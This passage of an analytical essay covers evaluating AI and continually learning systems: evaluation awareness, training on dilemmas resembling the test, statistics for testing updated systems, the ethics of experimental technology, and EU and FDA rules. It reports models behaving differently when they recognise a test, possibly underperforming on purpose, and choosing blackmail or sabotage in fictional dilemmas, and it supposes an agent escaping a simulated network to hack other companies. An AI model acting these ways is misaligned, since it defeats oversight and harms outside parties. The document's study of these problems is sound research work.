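
The evidence on u − v is mixed. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, and that the model had realised it was being tested. The perfect score alone isn't enough to tell how much of the good behaviour was due to that realisation. Better evidence comes from experiments that alter the model's recognition of the test while keeping the scenario the same. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes one on covert actions, which a model hides from its users. Reasoning about being tested could reduce such actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them.

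Other studies found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much like those that did not. It also cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they took their answers to be observed and when they did not. The two rates differed by more than one percentage point in only five models.

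These findings can all be true, since they concern different models and different kinds of behaviour. But they mean that no standard adjustment can correct a safety score. Even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it thinks somebody is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

When a model behaves well in a test it probably recognised, that is evidence of how it behaves when it believes it is being tested. The evidence carries over to real use to the extent that this belief doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Success on a test of ability is easier to interpret. A model that writes a correct proof can write one, whatever it believed at the time, provided it didn't find the answer by exploiting the test. A low score is more ambiguous, because the model could lack the ability or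 could be underperforming on purpose.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers can weaken the link between test and use themselves, by training on cases like those in the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured this at Anthropic. Their test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of the kind 22% of the time. They then trained copies of it on different material (a token is a word or part of one):

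| Extra training material | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises people about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

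The last two copies have the same score on the original test, but the copy trained on advice did best on a separate audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the other copy's test score without reducing its misbehaviour on the audit. A company that looked only at the original test would have believed that both copies had improved generally.

Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

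Kutasov and colleagues think the advice helped because it taught reasons as well as correct actions. When they skipped the step in which a model rewrote the advice to better fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The experiments mostly used smaller and older models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

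In December 2026, Lindsey said that alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model behave well, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This account is less hopeful than the earlier results but doesn't contradict them, since a few methods can generalise well while most do not. But it came from the same company seven months later, which is a reason to doubt that the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* had solved the problem.

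Training aimed at a benchmark can also improve behaviour outside it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Aiming at several benchmarks may have helped, because a narrow fix is less likely to work on all of them. Anthropic adds that the audits are only a stand-in for real-world behaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

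In all these studies, the useful evidence came from a test that the training had not targeted. Porter and colleagues similarly recommended in 2020 that developers know the mission in detail but not the exact measures testers would use to judge the system, and that they have no access to the test sites to collect training data. A buyer can ask which tests a developer used to guide training and give more weight to the others.

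### A success rate that depends on history

Some systems keep changing while people use them, through updates, retraining or stored memory. Suppose a bank's assistant answers customers' questions about their bills and keeps notes on how each case turned out. It succeeds 70% of the time in the first week of the month, then 75%, 80% and 85% over the next three weeks. The monthly average of 77.5% understates how well the assistant performs by the end of the month.

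We can write the system's chance of success as p(H), where H is its history so far. For a fixed system, p is the same whatever H is, so every observation is evidence about the same number, and more observations narrow the margin of error. For a learning system, each observation comes from a slightly different version and may help to produce the next one, so the bank has no single success rate to estimate. Another branch with the same software but different customers would have a different H, and perhaps a different p.

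This makes it hard to promise anything about such a system in advance. Marino and Tamburrini (2006) argue in *Learning robots and human responsibility* that the manufacturer of a learning robot may be unable to write a user manual guaranteeing that the robot will behave in a certain way under normal conditions. The test examples may not represent the robot's task well, which is a problem for any system, and even a theoretical guarantee that errors will be rare doesn't rule out disastrous ones.

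Testers can instead ask whether the system learns well. Demougeot, Trouilhet and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-Based Testing of Online Learning Programs*, distinguish a model, which makes decisions, from the learning program that builds it out of experience. Testing the learning program means checking a conditional claim:

for every history D in scope, if P₁(D) then P₂(M_D)

Here M_D is the model the program builds from the history D, P₁ is a property of the history, and P₂ is a property the model should have if the history has P₁. For example, if a robot learns its way around a building from routes that never use a certain corridor, it should not later navigate through that corridor.

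The researchers applied this to a program that assembles small applications from nearby devices and services and learns which ones its user prefers. In one scenario, Mary wants to book a room by voice. The voice component then disappears, so she books by typing. When the voice component comes back, the program should offer it again. The first two steps build a model and the third tests it, so every test case needs its own learning phase. The usual method of holding back part of the data for testing does not work here, because it does not account for how a particular sequence of experience leads to a particular model.

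The researchers write Mary's choices down in advance so that they can run such tests many times. *Scenario-based Automatic Testing of a Machine Learning Solution*, which describes the same program, points out that a real user may misunderstand what the program offers and give it misleading feedback. The program would then learn the wrong thing even though its learning method worked correctly.

### Why did success rise from 70% to 85%?

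The bank's manager may conclude that the assistant has learned from its notes. But the questions may also have become easier over the month, or the customers may have learned to ask them better.

Suppose that in the first week 60% of the questions were easy, and the assistant got 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. That gives

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

Each of these explanations then leads to 85% in the fourth week:

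| What changed | Share of easy questions | Success on easy questions | Success on hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant learned | 60% | 95% | 70% | 85% |
| The questions became easier | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Customers asked more clearly | 60% | 95% | 70% | 85% |

The overall figure fits all three explanations equally well, and data from more customers would not help. If the bank has recorded which questions were easy, it can identify the second explanation, because in that case only the mix of questions has changed. It still can't tell the assistant's learning from the customers' learning, because the first and third rows are identical. In practice, several of these changes probably happened together.

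The explanations lead to different decisions. If the assistant learned, the bank could copy the assistant's notes to other branches and expect a benefit there. If the questions became easier because a confusing tariff was no longer new, success may fall again at the next tariff change. If the customers learned, a branch with new customers would start near 70%, with or without the notes.

### Separating the causes

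The most direct solution is to save a frozen version, a copy that can't change, in the first week. In the fourth week, the bank sends each question at random to either the frozen version or the live one. Both then get the same mix of questions and the same customers. If the frozen version succeeds 78% of the time and the live one 85%, the rise splits into

85 − 70 = (85 − 78) + (78 − 70) = 7 + 8

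Seven points come from changes in the assistant, and eight from easier questions and more practised customers. The comparison of Epic's two sepsis models on the same patients worked in much the same way. To divide the eight points between easier questions and practice, the bank could look at customers who first use the assistant in the fourth week, since they have had no practice.

With 400 questions for each version, the margin of error on the seven-point difference is about five points either way. Four times as many questions would halve it. During the comparison, half of the customers get the version that is probably worse. If mistakes are expensive, the bank may prefer to run the frozen version in the background without showing customers its answers, but then it can't observe how they would have responded.

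A frozen version also goes out of date. After six months it may quote an old tariff, and customers will have got used to the live version's phrasing. The frozen version would then do worse than it did when the bank saved it, and the gap between the two versions would make the live one seem to have learned more than it had. By then the frozen version may also differ so much from the live one that its own test results are no longer useful. Saving a new copy every month keeps each comparison recent, although the bank then has to store and run more versions.

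The bank could also repeat a fixed set of tests, such as the same 200 archived questions every week. The questions cannot become easier, and no customers are involved. But an assistant that keeps notes might remember the questions, and its score would then improve for the same reason a model's does when it has been trained on the test. To prevent this, testers can run the questions on a temporary copy of the assistant each week and then delete the copy. They also have to keep checking that their answer key is still correct, and they can't use the set to learn about kinds of question that appeared after they wrote it.

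If researchers rather than customers supply the questions, they can put them in random order. A hard question is then as likely to come in the first week as in the fourth, which rules out the second explanation. Random order doesn't rule out the third if the same people ask the questions all month. Real customers' questions also come in bursts, for instance just after the bills go out. An assistant might learn better from a varied sequence than from 300 complaints about the same mistake, so results from a random order may not hold for real customers' questions.

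All three designs follow a single history. To find out how much p depends on H, testers need several copies with different histories. The bank might start five identical assistants, give each a different month of past questions, and test them all on the same 400 new ones. Suppose they get 85%, 88%, 71%, 86% and 90% right. The average is 84%, but the copy that scored 71% has barely improved, and with 400 questions its gap from the others is very unlikely to be chance. Perhaps in its first week that copy handled a run of customers whom the bank had overcharged, and it learned to treat customers who dispute a bill as usually right.

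A single trial could have followed any of the five. This design costs about five times as much as one trial and needs scripted customers, who will not react to a changed assistant as real ones would. It also helps to run each history more than once, because learning programs often make random choices and the same experience can lead to different results. For this reason, the tools for testing Mary's program repeat each scenario and average the scores. An average alone would hide a copy like the one at 71%, so testers should also look at the spread.

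### The case against fielding systems that keep learning

Porter and colleagues advised the US Defense Department in 2020 not to pursue systems whose decision-making changes during operations. They call "continuous learning" a misnomer because such systems continuously change, and a change can make them better, worse or no different. Testers would have to keep checking that each change was an improvement and hadn't damaged older skills.

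They also doubted that the benefits would materialise. OpenAI's game-playing bots needed 10,000 years of play, almost 9,000 times the 10,000 hours a person typically needs to reach the same level of skill. A computer can run games much faster than real time, but a robot that learns on the battlefield can collect experience only in real time.

Their alternative is periodic retraining. Systems in the field record unfamiliar situations, people check the records, and developers train an update on the sound ones. The update goes through a separate round of tests before developers send it to all the systems. Each version stays fixed while people use it, so testers can estimate its success rate. The whole fleet can also benefit from what one system encounters.

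If somebody insists on fielding a continuously learning system anyway, Porter and colleagues suggest certifying it again and again at several levels, as the armed forces do with people:

1. The unit that uses the system regularly runs a simple check that certain critical behaviours are still within limits.
2. Less often, an expert at the level of the battalion runs more detailed diagnostics.
3. At intervals set by the programme, all the systems receive the same formally tested upgrade.

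The third step, the upgrade, matters most for interpreting results. By then, a hundred robots that started out identical will each have had a different history, and the upgrade returns them all to one version that testers have studied. Between upgrades, the simple checks can find only the problems that somebody thought to check for.

### The case for letting them learn

Continual learning is attractive because the world also changes. The basic reason for it, according to Demougeot and colleagues, is that developers sometimes can't anticipate the data a system will encounter. A home robot can't train in every home beforehand. Porter and colleagues themselves accept that military systems can't stay the same while opponents change their tactics. They recommend measuring how well a system can adapt by giving its developers limited data, time and money to teach it a new skill, then checking that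 it still has the old ones.

A fixed version can fall behind as conditions change. Suppose the bank's assistant's success rate falls two points every month as tariffs and rules change, and the bank replaces it every six months. It will be 12 points below its starting level just before each replacement, and six points below on average. An assistant that kept up by learning would avoid that loss, but might occasionally learn something harmful that nobody notices for weeks. Which is worse depends on how fast conditions change, how bad the harmful lessons could be, and how quickly people would catch them. The case for learning may well be good for billing questions, but it is much weaker for a weapon, since one harmful lesson could kill people before anyone runs the next check.

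Language-model agents have changed the argument somewhat since 2020. Developers still seem mostly to train large models and release them as separate versions, as with the four Claude models in the audit figures above, which is close to the periodic retraining that Porter and colleagues recommended. But an agent can change between releases without any training, because it can save notes about a user or a task and read them the next time.

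One note can change what an agent does the next day, which weakens the objection here that learning takes too much experience but strengthens the objection about testing. If the bank's assistant writes down a wrong rule about refunds, it may apply the rule to every customer from then on. A safety assessment of the model as the developer released it is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has been collecting notes for six months.

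Notes have a practical advantage over retraining because people can read and delete them. They also make a frozen version easy to keep. The bank only has to save the notes as they were on the first day, then run the same model with the old notes and with the new ones. If the developer replaces the underlying model during the month, the frozen version changes too and the comparison stops working, so the bank needs the developer to keep the old model available until the experiment ends.

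## When is an experiment on a learning system over?

The bank can stop comparing its live assistant with the frozen version once it has enough answers from both. The number it needs is easiest to work out for a system that never changes.

Take a delivery robot with a fixed program. Its testers want to show that it fails in fewer than one scenario in a thousand, and they draw their test scenarios at random from its operational profile. If θ is the chance that it fails in any one scenario, the chance that it gets through t of them without a failure is

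(1 − θ)ᵗ

With θ at 0.001 and t at 3,000, this comes to 5%. A robot that fails once in a thousand scenarios, or more often, therefore has at most a 5% chance of a clean run that long. Testers who see one can be 95% confident that θ is lower. For any small θ, the number of scenarios they need is

t = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − θ) ≈ 3 / θ

because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ.

The 95% describes how often the test gives the right answer. The test would pass one in twenty of the robots that are exactly at the limit. The probability that this particular robot is good enough also depends on how good this developer's robots usually are.

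The rule also assumes that the testers fixed the number of scenarios in advance and counted every result. If the robot fails once and they leave it unchanged, they need about 4.7/θ scenarios in total, or 4,700 in this case. If they discard the result and start again, a robot at the limit has another 5% chance of a clean run. Over 20 attempts, its chance of at least one clean run is 64%. If they repair the fault, they have a different robot, and strictly the count goes back to zero.

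For very serious failures, the amount of testing needed soon becomes impractical. To show that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

### Passing every scenario on the list

Engineers often stop when they have covered every item on a list of scenarios. Zhao and colleagues argue that even full coverage leaves the residual risk unknown. Coverage measures which kinds of scenario the tests have included, while residual risk depends on how often the system fails in use. They define that second quantity, the probability of failure per scenario, as

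θ = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't, and Op(x) is how common the scenario is in real use. The integral is the share of real use in which the system fails.

Suppose a car passes one test in each of 100 logical scenarios, so its coverage is 100%. It might still fail 2% of the time in a logical scenario that makes up 20% of driving, which would put θ at 0.4% or more. Such a car would have had a 98% chance of passing the single test in that scenario. A car that fails once in a million scenarios would almost certainly have the same perfect record.

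Engineers can still estimate θ from a list by reweighting, as in the fog example, if they run enough tests in each logical scenario and know how common each one is. Zhao and colleagues would then base the decision to stop testing on how much residual risk the assessors will accept. They leave open what that level should be for a car, and whether it can be derived from human drivers' accidents.

### A new version every week

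Now suppose the robot's developer updates its program every Monday, and the testers can run 500 scenarios a week. They need six weeks to reach 3,000, and by then the developer has replaced the program five times. A week without failures supports only the claim that θ is below 3/500, or 0.6%, for that week's version.

After six clean weeks, the testers can add up the results and claim 0.1%, but only for the average failure rate of the six versions. Five perfect versions followed by one that fails 0.6% of the time would have that average too. So the testers can still claim only 0.6% for the current version and nothing for next Monday's, unless they assume that the versions are alike. Zhao and colleagues name software updates as one reason the failure rate may not be constant.

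The testers could put a number on that assumption by giving older results less weight. If each week's results count for a fraction f of the following week's, the total can never exceed

500 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 500 / (1 − f)

If f is one half, the total stays below 1,000 however many years the tests go on, and the testers can never get below 0.3%. For the total to approach 3,000, f has to be five sixths. Whether that is reasonable depends on how similar successive versions are in whatever makes the robot fail. People have to make the same judgement about two towns or two roads, and they can get it wrong in the same way. For example, an update meant to improve the robot's vision in fog might also make it worse at crossing driveways.

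Small differences between successive versions can also add up. If a developer releases every update that is at most half a percentage point worse than the version before, 20 updates can make the system 10 points worse. Testers should therefore also compare each version with a fixed standard.

A more promising approach is to run the old and new versions on the same scenarios. Let d be the share of scenarios in which the new version fails and the old one doesn't. Then

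θ(new) ≤ θ(old) + d

Suppose the developer freezes one version for six weeks and it completes 3,000 scenarios without a failure, so its failure rate is below about 0.1%. The testers then run the new version on 30,000 scenarios in a simulator and find no new failures, so d, the rate of new failures, is below about 0.01%. Each of these bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the new version's failure rate is below about 0.11% with at least 90% confidence.

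This works only if the simulator is accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking it against real tests and illustrate this with invented figures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want to be 95% sure that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the first calculation gives only 83%. They improve the simulator, get 58 near misses in another 2,000 scenarios, and just pass. They would then repeat the check as results from real use came in.

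Zhao and colleagues warn that this check is weak when failures are rare, because a small real sample will usually contain none. A simulator that misses the same failures would then appear to match reality. The delivery robot has this problem, because even if it fails once in a thousand scenarios, a sample of 500 real ones has only a 39% chance of including a failure.

### Can better statistics shorten the test?

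Bayesian methods let testers combine results with what they believed beforehand. The usual version needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible value of θ, which is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, one of the methods that Zhao and colleagues review, needs only a partial prior and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it.

For example, the robot's testers might be 90% sure before the week's tests that the new version fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios, and have no view about the other 10%. In the worst case, θ is exactly 0.01% with probability 90% and just above 0.1% with probability 10%. After t clean scenarios, the probability that θ is at most 0.1% is then at least

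0.9 × 0.9999ᵗ / (0.9 × 0.9999ᵗ + 0.1 × 0.999ᵗ)

The testers are 90% sure before the tests, 93% sure after 500 scenarios and 95% sure after about 830. That is far fewer than 3,000 scenarios, though still more than a week's work. If they had begun only 50% sure, they would have needed about 3,270 scenarios to reach 95%.

The saving therefore comes from the initial belief. If the testers were 90% sure because last week's version had done well, they have again assumed that the two versions are alike, and the calculation won't reveal whether that assumption is wrong. The method does stop them from being optimistic about the part of the prior they know nothing about. Zhao and colleagues consider finding suitable priors for automated vehicles an open problem.

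Sequential tests let testers look at the results after every scenario and stop early without raising the risk of error. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic method in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses, such as that the robot fails in 0.01% of scenarios (good) or in 0.1% (bad). The testers track how many times more probable the results are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Each scenario without a failure raises this ratio by about 0.09%, and each failure cuts it to a tenth. They accept the robot when the ratio reaches 19 and reject it when the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps each kind of error to about 5%.

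If the robot never fails, the ratio reaches 19 after about 3,270 scenarios, and a single failure adds about 2,560 more. Two failures within about the first 1,840 scenarios are enough to reject the robot. The method can therefore save a lot of time on a bad robot but none on a perfect one. It also assumes that θ stays the same throughout. If the testers restart the test every Monday, 500 clean scenarios raise the ratio only to about 1.6.

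Sequential methods are more useful for detecting a rise in failures once a system is in use. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, a week of 500 scenarios has a 99% chance of including at least one failure. An increase from 0.01% to 0.1% would usually go unnoticed that week, because the chance of seeing a failure is only 39%.

The simplest remedy may be to update less often. If a new version came out every three months, testers could spend six weeks on it and owners could then use it for the remaining seven. However, known faults would also stay in place longer, which may be unacceptable if one of them is dangerous or lets attackers in.

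### Does a change end the experiment?

The strict view that every update starts a new count has a philosophical counterpart. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, distinguishes an experimenter's control over the kind of system under study from control over the conditions in which it is studied. If the experimenter changes the kind of system after the experiment has begun, that experiment is over, and any further work belongs to a new one.

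On this view, the six weeks of robot tests look like six experiments. But Kroes leaves open what makes two systems the same kind, so people still have to judge whether an update is big enough to matter. The principle also seems to distinguish changes the experimenter makes, such as an engineer rewriting the robot's program, from changes the system was built to make, such as the bank's assistant adding to its notes. If the bank set out to study an assistant that learns, the learning is part of the behaviour under study and doesn't end the experiment. But the first new note may end it if the bank set out to measure the success rate of the assistant as it was on the first day.

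In a traditional experiment, the experimenter acts on the system from outside. Kroes's main argument is that this may not be possible for what he calls socio-technical systems, such as an electricity supply or public transport, which depend on laws and people as well as machines. It is unclear where such a system ends and its surroundings begin. The operators are part of the system, and they may go on strike or ignore a protocol they think is wrong. Several groups may try to redesign it from within, each with its own idea of the system's purpose. Kroes argues that if people redesign a technology during a trial, it is no longer clear what they have learned, or about what.

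The bank could easily get into this position. While the manager is measuring the assistant, call-centre staff may start passing it only the simple questions, and its supplier may change the model. The manager may also rewrite the assistant's instructions after a bad week.

Kroes concludes that introducing a new technology into society is not an experiment in the sense used in the natural and social sciences. That seems right for a national electricity grid, but too strong for many AI systems. The bank can still send each question at random to one of two versions, and the comparison is informative even if staff behave unpredictably, as long as they treat both versions alike. Kroes also accepts that full control is an ideal that even laboratory scientists don't always reach.

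Kroes also warns that ending an experiment doesn't always restore the system to its earlier state, and that unexpected behaviour can disable the controls people need to stop it. Kroes's example is the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster. In the bank's case, switching off the assistant would not bring back staff who had left because of it.

### Experiments without a planned end

Roboticists often change a machine between trials on purpose. Amigoni and Schiaffonati think such work deserves its own category, the explorative experiment, which they define as testing an artefact instead of a theory in order to improve the artefact step by step. The designers often run the experiment themselves, and they gain part of their control only after the machine is in its environment.

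Some of these trials adjust a software setting, while others confirm a hunch or try a robot in conditions its designers had not planned for. They can reveal facts that nobody predicted. Schiaffonati mentions neural networks that had to recognise places for autonomous vehicles, where researchers found only by experiment that some networks trained to categorise scenes did better than networks trained to recognise objects.

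Explorative experiments have no natural end. Designers can keep adjusting and retesting the robot until it works, so the last trial is a poor estimate of how well it works in general. It is like restarting the 3,000 scenarios after every failure until one run has no failures. Most of the 11 prize-winning papers that Amigoni and Schiaffonati surveyed only hinted at the earlier rounds and described the final, successful tests in detail. Amigoni and Schiaffonati acknowledge that explorative experiments may lead to over-optimistic conclusions because other people can seldom repeat them. A sensible team would explore first, then stop making changes and run a separate test with a fixed number of scenarios.

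### The people in the experiment

van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, asks a different question, which is when it is acceptable to try out a new technology on society. He calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of operating it that they can't readily judge its risks and benefits from that experience. He then draws up 16 conditions for introducing one responsibly, based on codes of ethics for medical research.

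Several of the conditions concern stopping. Somebody must monitor the risks and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment, and it must be clear whose job that is. The people affected should have a say in stopping it and be able to withdraw. The technology should spread gradually, without society becoming locked into it, since otherwise stopping may be too expensive. Van de Poel treats the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override and doesn't intend them as a checklist.

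Schiaffonati works through all 16 for rescue robots. A robot could have a large red emergency stop button, and it could start in small buildings without victims. A conscious victim should be able to refuse to be carried. Former victims could help plan the experiment, since people who are trapped can't.

In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) turn the conditions into steps for trials in schools. Researchers would write down their stopping rules before the trials begin, start with small controlled tests, and then run larger field trials. Dekker and colleagues recommend this gradual approach when teachers stay in control, and would require it when a teacher hands over oversight to the software, even briefly.

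Van de Poel defines a technology as experimental until people have enough experience of it, and how much is enough depends on the question. The world has more than fifty years' experience of running nuclear power stations but very little of storing their waste, which must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. After a year, the bank may know how well its assistant answers billing questions, but not whether its staff are forgetting how to answer them. Frequent updates make this harder to judge, because some of the experience is of versions that no longer exist.

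Conditions such as consent and withdrawal also require the experimenter to know who is taking part. Mollen (2025), in *Prototype Ethics*, calls the difficulty of identifying participants the "identification problem". In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road near Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its cars on public roads, so it could not have listed in advance everyone it was putting at risk, let alone asked for their consent.

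The same problem can continue after the trial. If researchers don't know whom they affected, they can't tell those people what happened or compensate them. Mollen's extreme case is France's nuclear testing in the Algerian Sahara, which ended in the 1960s. People later collected contaminated scrap metal from the sites and made it into jewellery and kitchen utensils, so the tests exposed people to radiation long after they ended.

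Learning systems could have a milder version of this problem. A customer who leaves the bank's trial may already have influenced the assistant's notes, which may affect how it treats other customers for months. The bank can delete the customer's record but may struggle to find every lesson the assistant drew from it.

How hard it is to identify the people in an experiment depends on the setting. Mollen points out that Facebook could, at least in theory, know exactly which users were in an experiment on their news feeds. Police officers who tested body cameras on the street had no list of the people involved. The bank is more like Facebook, at least for customers who log in.

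### Is all use an experiment?

If an experiment lasts as long as people are learning from a technology, it may never end. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* comes close to this view when it suggests that even a new bridge may be experimental to some degree. One objection is that the word "experiment" then no longer distinguishes anything. A company that sells a product and ignores the complaints would be experimenting as much as one that runs a careful trial. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose views *Editors' Overview* summarises, also wants to keep experiments distinct from observation. Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, criticises three possible reasons for treating new technologies as ongoing experiments.

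van de Poel's definition provides a partial reply, because it does exclude some things. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, while Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer and camera, was when it appeared. He also distinguishes between an experiment that simply happens because nobody can foresee the effects of a technology and one that people conduct deliberately and responsibly. The first kind can become the second if somebody monitors the effects and is prepared to act on them.

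The reply works for ethics, since people exposed to unknown risks need protection whether or not anyone records the results. It is less useful for deciding when an experiment is over. For that, it seems better to call something an experiment only if somebody has a question, a way to record the answer and a rule for when to stop. By this definition, the bank's month-long comparison of two versions is an experiment with an end date. Its later checks on the live assistant are monitoring, which should continue for as long as customers use the assistant.

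### Legal deadlines and planned changes

Regulators can't wait for agreement on when an experiment ends, so some laws set a time limit. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates real-world trials of high-risk systems, such as those that decide who can have a loan. Under Article 60, a trial may last no longer than necessary, and at most six months. The developer can extend it by up to six more months after notifying the authorities and explaining why. Participants normally have to give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Mollen notes that informed consent is one of the requirements that depend on knowing who the participants are. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would allow real-world trials for more kinds of product.

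At 500 scenarios a week, a full year of testing covers 26,000. If the system doesn't change and never fails, that is enough to show a failure rate below about one in 8,700. Showing a lower rate would take more scenarios than the legal time limit allows. If the developer updates the system every week, no version is tested on more than 500 scenarios.

A second set of rules covers systems already on the market. If the developer makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, it needs a new conformity assessment, the official check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the developer specified in advance and documented in that assessment are not substantial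 modifications.

The Act thus partly answers the question Kroes left open. A learning system legally remains the same system as long as it changes only in the ways its developer described. If it changes in an unplanned way, somebody still has to judge whether the change affects how the system meets the requirements, which means deciding how similar the new version is to the old one.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a comparable arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. For instance, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it at each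 hospital and release the retrained version only if it detects a stated share of cases in patients whose data was not used to train it.

With such a plan, the regulator assesses a procedure for changing the device instead of each new version. This suits a learning system well, but the procedure has to be strict if updates are frequent. Suppose one update in ten is unacceptable and the maker's test passes 5% of the unacceptable ones. With an update every week, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is

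1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)⁵² ≈ 23%

Four updates a year would reduce that to 2%.

The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act is less clear about tests that begin in a closed environment and end up affecting systems outside it. If an AI agent being tested in a simulated office network gets out and hacks another company's computers, the developer could argue that the exemption still covers the test.

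The wording of the Act gives this argument some support. It defines real-world testing partly by its purpose, as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. A developer whose agent escapes from a simulation did not set out to run such a trial. But the owners of the hacked computers would be affected as much as if the developer had, and nobody would have asked for their consent. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model already on sale. Even if the argument succeeds, the developer is exempt only from the AI Act and must still comply with other EU law during its tests.
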